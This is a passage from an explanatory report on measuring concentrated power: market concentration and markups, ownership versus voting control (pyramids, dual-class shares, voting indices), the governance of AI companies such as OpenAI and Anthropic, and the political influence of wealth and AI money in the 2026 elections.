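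Categories that are too broad can hide monopolies. Shapiro and Yurukoglu give the example of prescription drugs, which all fall under one code even though a heart patient can't take a cancer drug instead. If there were 100 equally common diseases and a different company had the only drug for each, the code's HHI would be 100, but every patient would face a monopolist.

Market concentration can rise nationally while falling locally. In another of Shapiro and Yurukoglu's examples, each city starts with one locally owned hardware store. Home Depot and Lowe's then expand across the country and replace the local owners, so every city has one of each. With 100 equal cities and equal sales for the two chains, the national HHI rises from 100 to 5,000. In each city, it falls from 10,000 to 5,000 because customers now have two stores to choose from.

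*Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, 2018) found this pattern in many American industries between 1990 and 2014. National concentration rose while local concentration fell, and the biggest companies contributed to both trends. When one of them opened a site, local concentration dropped and stayed lower for at least seven years. A Cato Institute brief of the same title, also by Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, reports that each new Walmart raised the number of competing stores in its ZIP code by about three quarters of a store, so Walmart drove out about one existing store for every four it opened.

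The local half of that finding is less certain. Shapiro and Yurukoglu, who are sympathetic to it, warn that the data provider estimated most of the local sales figures from broader totals. Other researchers found that it estimated more than 90 percent of the figures for large companies this way. Benkard and colleagues also mention a study by Smith and Ocampo that found retail concentration rising both locally and nationally up to 2012.

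Benkard and colleagues used survey data instead of industry codes. The survey asks about 25,000 Americans a year which brands they buy, and the researchers worked out which company owned each brand. Across 336 consumer markets, from chewing gum to car insurance, the median HHI fell from 2,362 in 1994 to 2,045 in 2019. But when they combined the products into broad sectors such as food, concentration rose, much as it does in the official statistics.

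In 2019, 39 percent of these markets were highly concentrated by the threshold then in force, 2,500. More than half would count as highly concentrated by today's threshold of 1,800, since the median market is above it. When markets are defined by official industry codes, concentration instead appears low but slowly rising. In manufacturing, the median C4 rose from about 39 percent to 43 percent between 1982 and 2012, though Shapiro and Yurukoglu cite research that finds no rise once imports are included.

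The consumer survey omits local services such as hospitals and most of what businesses sell to one another. Some markets it covers became much more concentrated. In car rental, the HHI rose from 1,937 to 3,677, according to the NBER's *Market Concentration Has Declined from the Consumer Perspective*.

### A century of growing companies

Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) digitised statistics from American corporate tax returns from 1918 to 2018 for *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*. The tax authority had published the number of companies in each size band and their combined assets, sales or income. Kwon and colleagues estimated how companies were distributed within each band and calculated the share held by the largest companies. They couldn't calculate an HHI, because that requires the size of every company.

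The largest 1 percent of corporations held 70 percent of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97 percent in 2018. The share held by the largest 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent. The top 1 percent's share of sales also grew, from 60 percent in 1959 to 80 percent in 2018.

America had about 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 0.1 percent grew from around 460 companies to 5,800. Many tiny new companies could therefore raise the top share without any large company growing. Kwon and colleagues tested for this by measuring the top 1 percent against the top 10 percent, and by tracking fixed numbers of companies, and still found a rise. In manufacturing, the 100 largest companies owned around 20 percent of assets in 1909 and over 50 percent by the 1970s.

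Recent antitrust policy does not easily explain when concentration rose. In manufacturing, the top 1 percent's share of assets went from 70 percent in the 1950s to 85 percent in the 1970s, although American merger policy was unusually strict in the 1960s. In services and retail, most of the increase came later. Critics of American policy often hold up European regulators as a model, but Shapiro and Yurukoglu report that industry-level C4 rose in Europe too, by 4 to 7 percentage points from an average of around 30 percent. Technology that favours large companies would explain both patterns more easily than a change in American enforcement, though weak enforcement could still have increased concentration in particular markets.

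Kwon and colleagues make no claim about market power, and their data give reason to be cautious about inferring it. Profits as a share of sales fell gradually from the 1940s to the 1980s and then rose slightly, with no long-run trend. A measure that has climbed for most of a century also has a drawback as an early warning, because it gives no reason to worry about one decade more than the next.

### Have markups risen?

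The best-known evidence that market power has grown comes from Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger. They used the accounts of publicly listed companies and, as Shapiro and Yurukoglu report, estimated that the average US markup, weighted by company revenue, rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in the late 2010s. *Artificial Intelligence*, the study of supply chains, notes that the companies with the highest markups accounted for most of the increase.

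No company publishes its marginal cost, so De Loecker and colleagues had to infer it. Their method amounts to:

markup = θ × revenue ÷ cost of variable inputs

Variable inputs are things a company can quickly buy more of, such as materials. θ is the percentage by which output grows when the company uses 1 percent more of them. In a perfectly competitive market, a company would spend a fraction θ of its revenue on these inputs. If it spends less, the method attributes the gap to a price above marginal cost. De Loecker and colleagues used an accounting line called the cost of goods sold as the cost of variable inputs.

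Critics have focused on the use of cost of goods sold. Shapiro and Yurukoglu argue that it includes some costs that don't vary with output, so the result is closer to operating profitability than to a true markup. Cost of goods sold also leaves out spending such as research and head-office costs. Suppose θ is 0.85 and a company has revenue of $100 and a cost of goods sold of $70. Its estimated markup is 0.85 × 100/70, or 1.21. If the company automates its factory and spends the $17 it saves on software engineers, whose pay counts as research, its cost of goods sold falls to $53 and its estimated markup rises to 1.60. Its total costs and profits haven't changed.

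The Sling replies that this matters for the trend only if companies have changed how they record their costs, and that nobody has shown they have. That is a fair point about bookkeeping, but automation really did lower the factory's marginal cost, with no change in how the factory records it. The factory's markup is therefore measured correctly, but it still doesn't show whether the company makes excess profits.

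Profits help show how much of the increase could be of this kind. A markup of 1.21 leaves about 17 cents of each dollar of sales after marginal costs, and a markup of 1.61 leaves 38 cents. If companies had kept the extra 21 cents as profit, profit margins would have risen sharply. Kwon and colleagues found only a slight rise after the 1980s, which suggests that most of the money went on overheads and research, or that the markup estimates are too high. A different measure, pre-tax profit per dollar of operating expenses, rose from about 5 cents for much of the twentieth century to over 20 cents recently, according to The Sling. Kwon and colleagues' figures cover all corporations, including unlisted ones, so they are probably a better guide to the whole economy. Profits at the largest listed companies may well have grown much more.

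A large company has different markups in its different businesses. Official statistics class Sony as a maker of semiconductors and other electronics, but Shapiro and Yurukoglu point out that it also sells games, films, music and life insurance. The company's average markup could stay flat while it came to dominate one of these markets.

Pellegrino (2025), in *Product Differentiation and Oligopoly*, takes a newer approach that avoids fixed market boundaries. He uses the text of company filings to estimate how similar companies' products are, and treats the economy as a network of rivals. For 1995 to 2021, he divides each company's markup into a part due to its quality-adjusted productivity and a part due to its position among competitors. He also estimates that consumers' gains from these companies' products, beyond what they pay, are almost three times the companies' profits. Dividing markups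 this way is useful because both sides of the debate agree that some companies have high markups but disagree about why.

### Better companies or weaker competition?

In 1973 the economist Harold Demsetz argued that a market may become concentrated because its best company outgrows the others. Chad Syverson wrote in 2019 that more concentration can accompany either more competition or less. For instance, if the internet makes prices easy to compare, customers will leave expensive sellers for the cheapest one, which will grow.

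A standard textbook model shows how market share and markups can mislead. Two companies sell an identical product that costs each of them $40 a unit to make. Nobody would buy it at $100, and each $1 cut in the price adds one sale. Each company chooses the output that maximizes its profit, given what the other produces. Then either one company cuts its unit cost to $10, or the two merge without lowering their costs.

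| | HHI | Average markup | Price | Largest company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal companies | 5,000 | 1.5 | $60 | $400 |
| One cuts its cost to $10 | 6,800 | 4.25 | $50 | $1,600 |
| The two merge | 10,000 | 1.75 | $70 | $900 |

The HHI and the average markup rise after both the invention and the merger. The markup rises far more after the invention, even though customers pay less after it and more after the merger, so someone comparing markups would wrongly identify the invention as the harmful case.

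Shapiro and Yurukoglu think that much of what has happened in the US economy resembles the invention. They cite Sharat Ganapati's finding that output and productivity tended to grow faster in industries that became more concentrated. ITIF's *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026), a think tank's defence of the same view, argues that there is no established way to tell from rising concentration or markups alone whether competition has weakened. But a 2019 study by Grullon, Larkin and Michaely, cited in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that over three quarters of US industries had become more concentrated since the late 1990s, with higher margins and no matching gain in efficiency.

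Critics also doubt that the winners won only on merit. The Sling lists acquisitions that helped today's leaders, such as Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick and Facebook's purchase of Instagram, and counts 117 acquisitions by Amazon since 1998. It also notes that two federal courts have found Google to be an illegal monopolist, one in search and one in advertising technology. Shapiro and Yurukoglu accept that competition has declined in some markets but object to inferring a general decline from economy-wide averages. On that narrower point, they are more convincing than their critics. They still consider such averages useful as an "early warning system" that helps researchers choose which industries to examine.

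AI will make these measures harder to interpret. Shapiro and Yurukoglu note that technologies with high fixed costs and low marginal costs tend to raise concentration and markups even when competition is healthy. An AI model is expensive to train and cheap to run for one more user, so its developer needs a high markup to recover the cost of training.

### Power without wrongdoing

The efficiency objection is about whether customers suffer. Shapiro and Yurukoglu explicitly leave aside whether large companies have gained political power, which would take different evidence to assess. They think rules on campaign finance, lobbying and media ownership are the direct way to control such power.

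That omission is crucial for a warning about concentrated power. In the textbook example, the company that cut its costs ends up with $1,600 in profit, more than the merged company's $900. It could use that money to hire lobbyists or buy a newspaper, and a politician who depended on its support would have no reason to care how the company had earned it. *Artificial Intelligence* summarises the work of the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to acquire political power. Large profits create the motive, because a company that earns them has more to lose from a new law than one that barely breaks even.

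This has led to disagreement about what antitrust law is for. Conversable Economist's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines Will Remain* (2025) lists the political danger of large companies and their rich owners among the justifications people give for stricter merger policy. The Sling argues that antitrust can limit political power by stopping companies from buying up whole industries or forcing them to sell what they have bought. Those remedies work much better against companies that grew through acquisitions than against companies that became dominant by building a better product.

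How long a company's power lasts depends partly on how it won its market share. A company that leads because its product is better can lose that lead when a rival makes a better one. Gorilla Glue began to challenge Elmer's and Krazy, two leading glue brands with the same owner, in 1999 and had more than 30 percent of the market by 2019, according to the NBER. Benkard and colleagues found that concentration fell at least as fast in the most concentrated markets as in the median one, as one would expect if high profits attract challengers. A leader that can buy its challengers, or persuade the government to keep them out, is much closer to being entrenched, even if its market share is no higher.

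### Companies that are large in many markets

Market-by-market measures miss the combined size of companies that operate in many markets. If a country had 100 markets of equal size, each divided equally among five companies, every market would have an HHI of 2,000. The country might have 500 separate companies, each with 0.2 percent of national sales, or the same five companies in every market, each with 20 percent of national sales. The merger guidelines would treat every market identically in both cases, but in the second case five chief executives could together run the economy.

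The United States has moved some way in that direction. Benkard and colleagues found that concentration fell within products but rose within sectors. The NBER reports that they suggest this may have happened because successful companies kept entering neighbouring markets. Chicago Booth's *Does America Have an Antitrust Problem?* gives Nestlé, Kraft Heinz and Visa as examples of companies that dominate at the corporate level even as concentration in individual products falls. When Nestlé enters another company's market, shoppers get more choice but Nestlé also gets bigger, and a product-level measure will show only the improvement.

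Kwon and colleagues' method catches more of this, because they count each company as a whole instead of dividing it among its markets. But they still treat companies as separate unless one owns at least 80 percent of another. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that shareholders can exert influence through chains of holdings without a majority stake in any of the companies. If one investor had a decisive stake in all five of a market's equal competitors, the HHI would still be 2,000.

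## How is control of companies measured, as distinct from ownership?

A person can run a company while owning only a small part of it. One way is a pyramid, in which the person owns just over half of a company, which owns just over half of another, and so on. With 51 percent at each of three levels, the owner wins every ordinary vote in all three companies but has a claim on only a fraction of the last one's profits:

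0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.133, or 13.3 percent

The other shareholders are entitled to 86.7 percent of the profits and can't outvote the owner. In the 1920s the Van Sweringen brothers, two Cleveland property developers, used a pyramid of companies to control American railways. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means calculated in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that an investment of under $20 million was enough to control eight large railways with more than $2 billion in assets.

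Dual-class shares do the same thing within one company. Insiders keep special shares with extra votes, usually ten each, and the public buys shares with one vote. If the special shares make up a fraction s of the equity, then:

insiders' share of votes = 10s ÷ (10s + 1 − s)

This reaches one half when s is 1/11, so 9.1 percent of the equity is enough for half the votes. Someone who used such shares at each level of a three-level pyramid could hold half the votes in every company with a claim on about $1 of every $1,331 of the last company's profits.

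Dual-class shares have become much more common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Big investors have opposed the practice for years, but it hasn't obviously cost them money. Technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. That may be partly because only founders with very promising companies can persuade investors to give up their votes.

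### Who can swing a vote?

Counting votes can also mislead. Suppose shareholders A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 percent of the votes, and a motion needs more than half to pass. A can pass it with either B or C, but B and C can't pass it without A. C therefore has as much say as B, despite having one forty-ninth as many votes.

Voting power indices measure how often each shareholder is decisive. The Banzhaf index counts how many winning coalitions would lose without each shareholder. Here the winning coalitions are A and B, A and C, and all three together. A is essential to all of them, B only to the first and C only to the second, so A has three fifths of the power and B and C have one fifth each. The Shapley–Shubik index instead measures how often each shareholder completes a majority when shareholders join one at a time, across all possible orders. A does so in four of the six orders, and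 B and C in one each, so A has two thirds of the power and B and C have one sixth each. If A bought C's 1 percent, A would have all the power on both indices.

The indices can give very different results when a company has many small shareholders. Suppose one investor has 20 percent and 80 others have 1 percent each. If the small shareholders vote independently and are equally likely to vote for or against, a motion passes 98 percent of the time with the large investor's support and 1 percent of the time without it. The difference, 97 percent, is the investor's power as Dahl defined it, and the Banzhaf index is based on the same probability. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the investor only 25 percent, because it allows for the small shareholders voting together. A 20 percent stake can therefore give near-total control or rather little, depending on whether the other shareholders can organise.

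### Counting Morgan's directors

In 1912 and 1913 a House of Representatives committee led by Arsène Pujo investigated whether a "money trust" of New York bankers controlled American business. It counted the directorships held by partners of J. P. Morgan & Co. and by directors of four allied banks and trust companies. It found 341 directorships in 112 corporations, whose combined resources or capitalisation came to $22.2 billion. The corporations included 32 transport systems, 34 banks and trust companies and 10 insurers.

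For comparison, American output in 1913 was about $40 billion. But the $22.2 billion counts the whole of every company in which the group had even one director, and the group averaged only three directors per company, usually a minority of the board. Morgan told the committee that he had no power over any industry. The committee thought the directorships mattered because the bankers also sold these companies' securities and lent them money, so a company that defied the bankers might struggle to raise funds.

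The count also doesn't show whether the bankers' influence did any harm. In *Did J. P. Morgan's Men Add Value?* (1991), the economist Bradford DeLong estimated that having a Morgan partner on the board raised the value of a company's shares by about 30 percent. Investors may have expected the partners to replace bad managers or to suppress competition. DeLong thought both explanations had some merit.

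The directorships were a much better warning sign than Morgan's wealth. He died in 1913 with about $70 million besides his art collection, less than 0.2 percent of US output, compared with Rockefeller's 2.3 percent. An observer who looked only at the largest fortunes would have missed the man Congress considered the most powerful in American finance.

### Berle and Means's forecast

Berle and Means studied the 200 largest American corporations outside banking, which held about 49 percent of all non-bank corporate wealth at the start of 1930. One person or a small group owned most of the shares in only 11 percent of these companies. Another 23 percent had a dominant minority shareholder, and 21 percent had a controller who relied on a legal device such as a pyramid or special voting shares. The largest group made up 44 percent of the companies and held 58 percent of the assets. Berle and Means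 thought no shareholder in these companies owned enough shares to control them. The Pennsylvania Railroad's largest shareholder, for example, owned about a third of 1 percent. The managers of such companies nominated the directors and collected the votes of shareholders who didn't attend meetings, so they effectively chose the directors who were supposed to supervise them.

But they had firm evidence of management control for only about half of the companies in that group and presumed it for the rest, as the sociologist Maurice Zeitlin pointed out in 1974. A family can hide a controlling stake behind trusts and holding companies, so failing to find a controlling owner doesn't prove that there isn't one.

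Berle and Means also projected the corporations' growth. From 1909 to 1929 the assets of the 200 largest grew by about 5.4 percent a year, while those of all non-bank corporations grew by about 3.6 percent. If that continued for 20 years, the giants' share would be:

49% × (1.054 ÷ 1.036)²⁰ ≈ 70%

At the faster rates of 1924 to 1929, it would reach 85 percent by 1950. They added that the 200 companies would absorb practically all industrial activity within 30 to 40 years.

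That did not happen. Later estimates put the share of the 200 largest at around 40 percent in the 1950s and 1960s, lower than when Berle and Means wrote. They had measured the level of concentration reasonably well, but they had no strong reason to forecast that the largest companies would keep outgrowing the rest, and small differences in growth rates compound into large differences over decades.

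The share held by Kwon and colleagues' top 0.1 percent of corporations kept rising, so measuring that group instead would have changed the verdict. But the number of corporations in the group also grew more than tenfold, so its rising share doesn't show that a warning about 200 companies was right.

### The network of global control

*The Network of Global Corporate Control* (2011), by Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston, used a 2007 database of 37 million companies and investors to map the ownership of 43,060 transnational corporations. It traced their shareholders, their shareholders' shareholders and their subsidiaries, which produced a network of about 600,000 companies and people with a million ownership links.

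They next had to convert ownership into control, and tried three rules. Under the first, a 30 percent stake gives 30 percent of the control. Under the second, anyone with more than half gets all of it. The third gives extra weight to shareholders who are large compared with the others. They then passed control along the chain:

control held by i = sum over all companies j of Cᵢⱼ × (revenue of j + control held by j)

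Here Cᵢⱼ is the fraction of company j that i controls under the chosen rule. Suppose Anna owns 60 percent of a bank, which owns 60 percent of an airline, and each company has $100 million in revenue. Under the majority rule, the bank controls the airline's $100 million, and Anna controls $200 million. Under the proportional rule, the bank controls $60 million, and Anna controls 0.6 × (100 + 60), or $96 million. Vitali and her coauthors also had to correct for companies that own shares in each other, because the formula would otherwise count the same control repeatedly.

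They found that 737 shareholders held 80 percent of the control over the transnational corporations' revenue. Loops of ownership connected a core of 1,318 companies. Within that core, 147 companies held nearly 40 percent of the control, including almost complete control over one another. About three quarters of the 147 were financial companies.

Many of these financial companies hold shares for clients, who receive the profits and can take their money elsewhere. Fund managers do usually cast the votes, though, so this is a stronger reason to doubt that the 147 are wealthy than to doubt that they are influential. A more serious problem is that the study can't show that they act together. Lehman Brothers was among the 147, and the others did not save it from bankruptcy in 2008. Abeltino and colleagues suggest asking separately who makes the decisions at the end of an ownership chain and which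 intermediaries pass that control along.

Later researchers studied how fund managers vote. Jan Fichtner, Eelke Heemskerk and Javier Garcia-Bernardo reported in *Hidden Power of the Big Three?* (2017) that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, taken together, were the largest shareholder in 88 percent of S&P 500 companies. Each coordinated its votes across its funds but mostly sided with management. In *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that the three cast about 25 percent of the votes at these companies and might cast 40 percent within two decades. Like Berle and Means's forecast, the projection assumes that a trend will continue. It could fail because fund managers have started to let some clients choose how to vote, which would spread control without changing who is listed as the shareholder.

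### Founders with extra votes

The founders of several leading AI companies have kept most of the votes. Published figures for Musk's share of the votes at SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, differ, but all are high enough to win every ordinary vote. Fortune (2026) reported 79 percent of the votes with 42 percent of the equity. investingLive (2026) cited 85.1 percent from the company's May filing, and JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* reported more than 82 percent from an amended prospectus in June.

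SpaceX's charter protects Musk's control in two further ways. As long as any ten-vote share exists, the holders of those shares elect 51 percent of the directors and can remove them. CII (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, complained about this in a letter to the company. Also, only the holders of ten-vote shares can dismiss Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he has most of their votes. The Deccan Chronicle notes that even at companies dominated by their founders, the board usually keeps formal authority to remove the chief executive.

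In early 2024 Musk wanted about 25 percent of the votes at Tesla, which he called "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned", according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). His control of SpaceX is stronger, because nobody can overturn him there. A fall in SpaceX's share price between June and August cut his fortune almost in half but took away none of his votes. Voting control is therefore a much steadier measure than wealth, but it has to be combined with the size of the company, since the sole owner of a corner shop also has 100 percent of the votes.

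Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta and controls about 60 percent of the votes, according to the same article. The dual-class formula gives almost exactly 60 percent for someone whose 13 percent is all ten-vote shares. Meta's directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then elect new directors.

At the end of 2024, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, with roughly 12 percent of the equity. They could outvote all the other shareholders if they agreed. But each had only about a quarter of the votes and would need other shareholders' support if the two disagreed, so their combined share overstates the control that either had alone.

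### Who can remove whom at OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI and Anthropic have given the right to choose directors to bodies that are supposed to put a public mission first. At OpenAI that body is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. When the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation held 26 percent of the equity and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But the Foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time. The company's charter also protects the Foundation's special shares against amendments that would give other shares a vote on directors, according to its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). A network study based only on shareholdings would badly misjudge who controls OpenAI, ranking Microsoft slightly above the Foundation.

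On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. Delaware's attorney general obtained this condition, according to Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

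The Foundation's independence from the company is questionable, however. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. According to court testimony reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), firing the chief executive, Sam Altman, now takes the votes of two thirds of the company's non-employee directors, whereas it used to take a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. If Altman is the only employee on a company board of nine, three of the other eight directors could block his dismissal. The Foundation could replace those directors, but its own board consists largely of the same people.

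Anthropic splits control between its founders and a trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its Long-Term Benefit Trust has no economic stake but elects, and can generally remove, a majority of the directors. In practice, the trust elects four of the seven. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, which lets them choose the other three directors. According to Lichtenberg, if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

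The founders own roughly 10 percent of the equity, judging by Lichtenberg's share counts. If they give away 80 percent of that, as they have pledged, they would own about 2 percent of the company but still hold 50.1 percent of the vote. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Amazon has 14.6 percent of the equity and Google 13.4 percent, and that neither can vote on general matters.

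The trust's majority on the board, four seats out of seven, depends on one seat that it does not fully control. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that a board committee can reject the trust's nominee for that seat, or its attempt to remove the director without alleging misconduct, and put the decision to a vote of employees. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

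A voting index shows how much power depends on that one seat. If the trust can count on all four of its directors, it has all the voting power on the board. If the employees choose the director for the disputed seat, the trust has three reliable directors, the founders have three and the employees have one. Any two of these groups make a majority, so each has a third of the power. This calculation assumes that directors vote the way whoever chose them wants, but they may well vote as they please.

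| Company | Who has control | Share of equity | Power over directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 42% | Elects and removes the whole board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% | Elects the whole board |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 12% (2024) | Elect the whole board if they agree |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26% (October 2025) | Appoints and removes the whole board |
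| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven, one with a possible employee vote |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | About 10% | Elect three of seven |

### What outsiders can't see

A share register wouldn't show who chooses the trustees of Anthropic's trust or what limits their power. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees choose their own successors, so the trust's independence depends on people whom shareholders can't replace. In early October 2026, before the company published its listing documents, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the agreement governing the trust was secret, as was a separate voting agreement that might restrict which directors the trust could appoint. It added that the trust agreement presumably also lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

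Voting rights also don't determine who makes the most important day-to-day decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer who studies AI governance, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic to leave decisions about releasing a dangerous model to the board. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the safety committee steps in.

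Contracts can also give outsiders leverage over a company without giving them votes. Anthropic's suppliers have rights over when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't prove that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

Even complete legal control can fail when someone uses it. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The employees could force the board to retreat because OpenAI could not run without them. Automation would weaken that check, so it would matter more who could legally dismiss the chief executive and who could give the AI systems orders.

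## How can the political influence of wealth be measured?

Even people who control a company have to obey the law, so they can gain a great deal by changing it. Researchers measure either the effort behind this influence or its effect. Effort is what rich people and companies put in, such as donating, lobbying, owning news outlets and holding public office. Effect is whether governments then do what the rich want, even when other people want something else.

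Effort is easier to measure than effect because American campaigns and lobbyists have to report their spending. The effect matters more, because someone who spends a fortune and changes nothing has no power in Dahl's sense. To measure it, researchers have to wait until a proposal passes or fails and then estimate what would have happened without the money.

### Donations, lobbying, media and office

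Krugman cites a New York Times analysis which found that 300 billionaires made 19 percent of all political contributions in the 2024 US election. *The great power gap* (Rogelberg 2026) reports a similar figure from the charity Oxfam, which found that 100 billionaire families supplied one dollar in six. The Forbes 400 own less than 4 percent of American household wealth, so billionaires' share of political money is around five times their share of wealth.

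Musk gave $486 million to super PACs in the 2026 midterm elections, according to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate's campaign. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) puts the total raised for these elections at over $16 billion, so Musk gave about 3 percent of it. His donations were about 0.055 percent of his fortune, the same proportion as a household with $250,000 giving about $137.

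Wealthy donors in Rockefeller's time gave on a similar scale relative to GDP. Krugman (2025) writes that Mark Hanna, who ran William McKinley's 1896 presidential campaign, is thought to have raised $4 million, mostly from rich industrialists. The same share of GDP today would be around $7 billion. Standard Oil reportedly gave $250,000 of it, or about $440 million by the same conversion, which is close to what Musk gave in 2026.

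Lobbying totals are harder to interpret, because organisations that lobby Congress must report each quarter how much they spent and on which issues, but not which side they took. A company that spent $1 million to defeat an AI safety bill and one that spent $1 million to pass it would look the same in the totals. The reports also miss favours that come later. Krugman gives the example of Billy Tauzin, a congressman who helped write a 2003 drug coverage law that was very generous to drug companies, and who became the highly paid head of their lobbying group in 2005. A legislator who hopes for a job like that has a reason to please an industry before it has spent anything.

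The economist Andrea Prat has proposed measuring each media owner's share of attention, because public ownership records don't show how many people each owner reaches. Someone who gets all their news from CBS adds one person to its owner's total, while someone who splits their time equally between CBS and three other outlets adds a quarter. The measure gives extra weight to people who would hear nothing else if an owner slanted the news, but it can't show whether the owner does slant it. Krugman says that Larry Ellison bought CBS to turn it into a conservative channel and was on track to do the same to CNN, but a different owner might leave the journalists alone.

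Oxfam also estimates that billionaires are 4,000 times more likely to hold political office than other people. That ratio sounds extreme partly because so few people hold office. If one ordinary person in 50,000 did, the estimate would mean that 8 percent of billionaires did. The ratio also doesn't show whether the wealth or the office came first. According to Krugman, Forbes calculated that Donald Trump's wealth grew by $4.2 billion after he returned to the White House, so office can also lead to wealth.

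### What did AI money buy in 2026?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). That is about half a percent of all the money raised. Much of it came from two opposing networks: Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national standard, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Anthropic is one of Public First's main backers, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its CEO, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

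The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for the House. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, so a count of wins and losses would record a victory for Leading the Future, even though the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

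Win rates can also mislead because donors choose which races to enter. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million on candidates who lost.

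Other big donors fared badly too. Musk spent more than $200 million to help the Republican Ken Paxton win a Senate seat in Texas, and Paxton lost by about 10 points. The election forecaster Logan Phillips told Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, that outside spending has long predicted results poorly, and that donations from ordinary people predict them much better. But donors often try to rescue candidates who are in trouble, so heavy spending may accompany defeat even if it wins votes. Donations from ordinary people probably predict victory mostly because popular candidates attract them.

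A donor may also gain influence without changing who wins. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge told The Intercept that the goal may be to have a few friends in Congress who can stop regulation. The threat of spending can also influence politicians, for example if a senator drops an AI bill because Leading the Future might spend $10 million against her. The network's accounts would then show only unspent money, so low spending could mean either that a donor is weak or that nobody dares to oppose them.

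In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether congressional offices were more likely to grant meetings to people they knew were donors. A campaign group asked 191 offices for meetings with local supporters, all of whom had donated to political campaigns, and the researchers randomly chose which offices would be told about the donations. Of the offices that were told, 12.5 percent arranged a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 percent of the others. In Dahl's formula, the power of being known as a donor is the difference between these rates, about 0.10. Random assignment provides the comparison that is usually missing, but the experiment measured only meetings, which may not change votes.

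### Whose preferences become policy?

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of wealth on policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a proposed change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution ("average citizens") and at the 90th percentile ("economic elites"), and recorded whether the government made the change within four years.

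Gilens and Page then looked at the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, such as business lobbies, unions and the National Rifle Association:

net alignment = ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups against + 1)

Groups with only a mild preference count as half. The logarithms reduce the effect of each extra group, so three groups in favour with none against score 1.39, while 13 in favour with 10 against score only 0.24. The regression combines all of this:

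outcome = a + b₁ × average citizens + b₂ × economic elites + b₃ × interest groups + error

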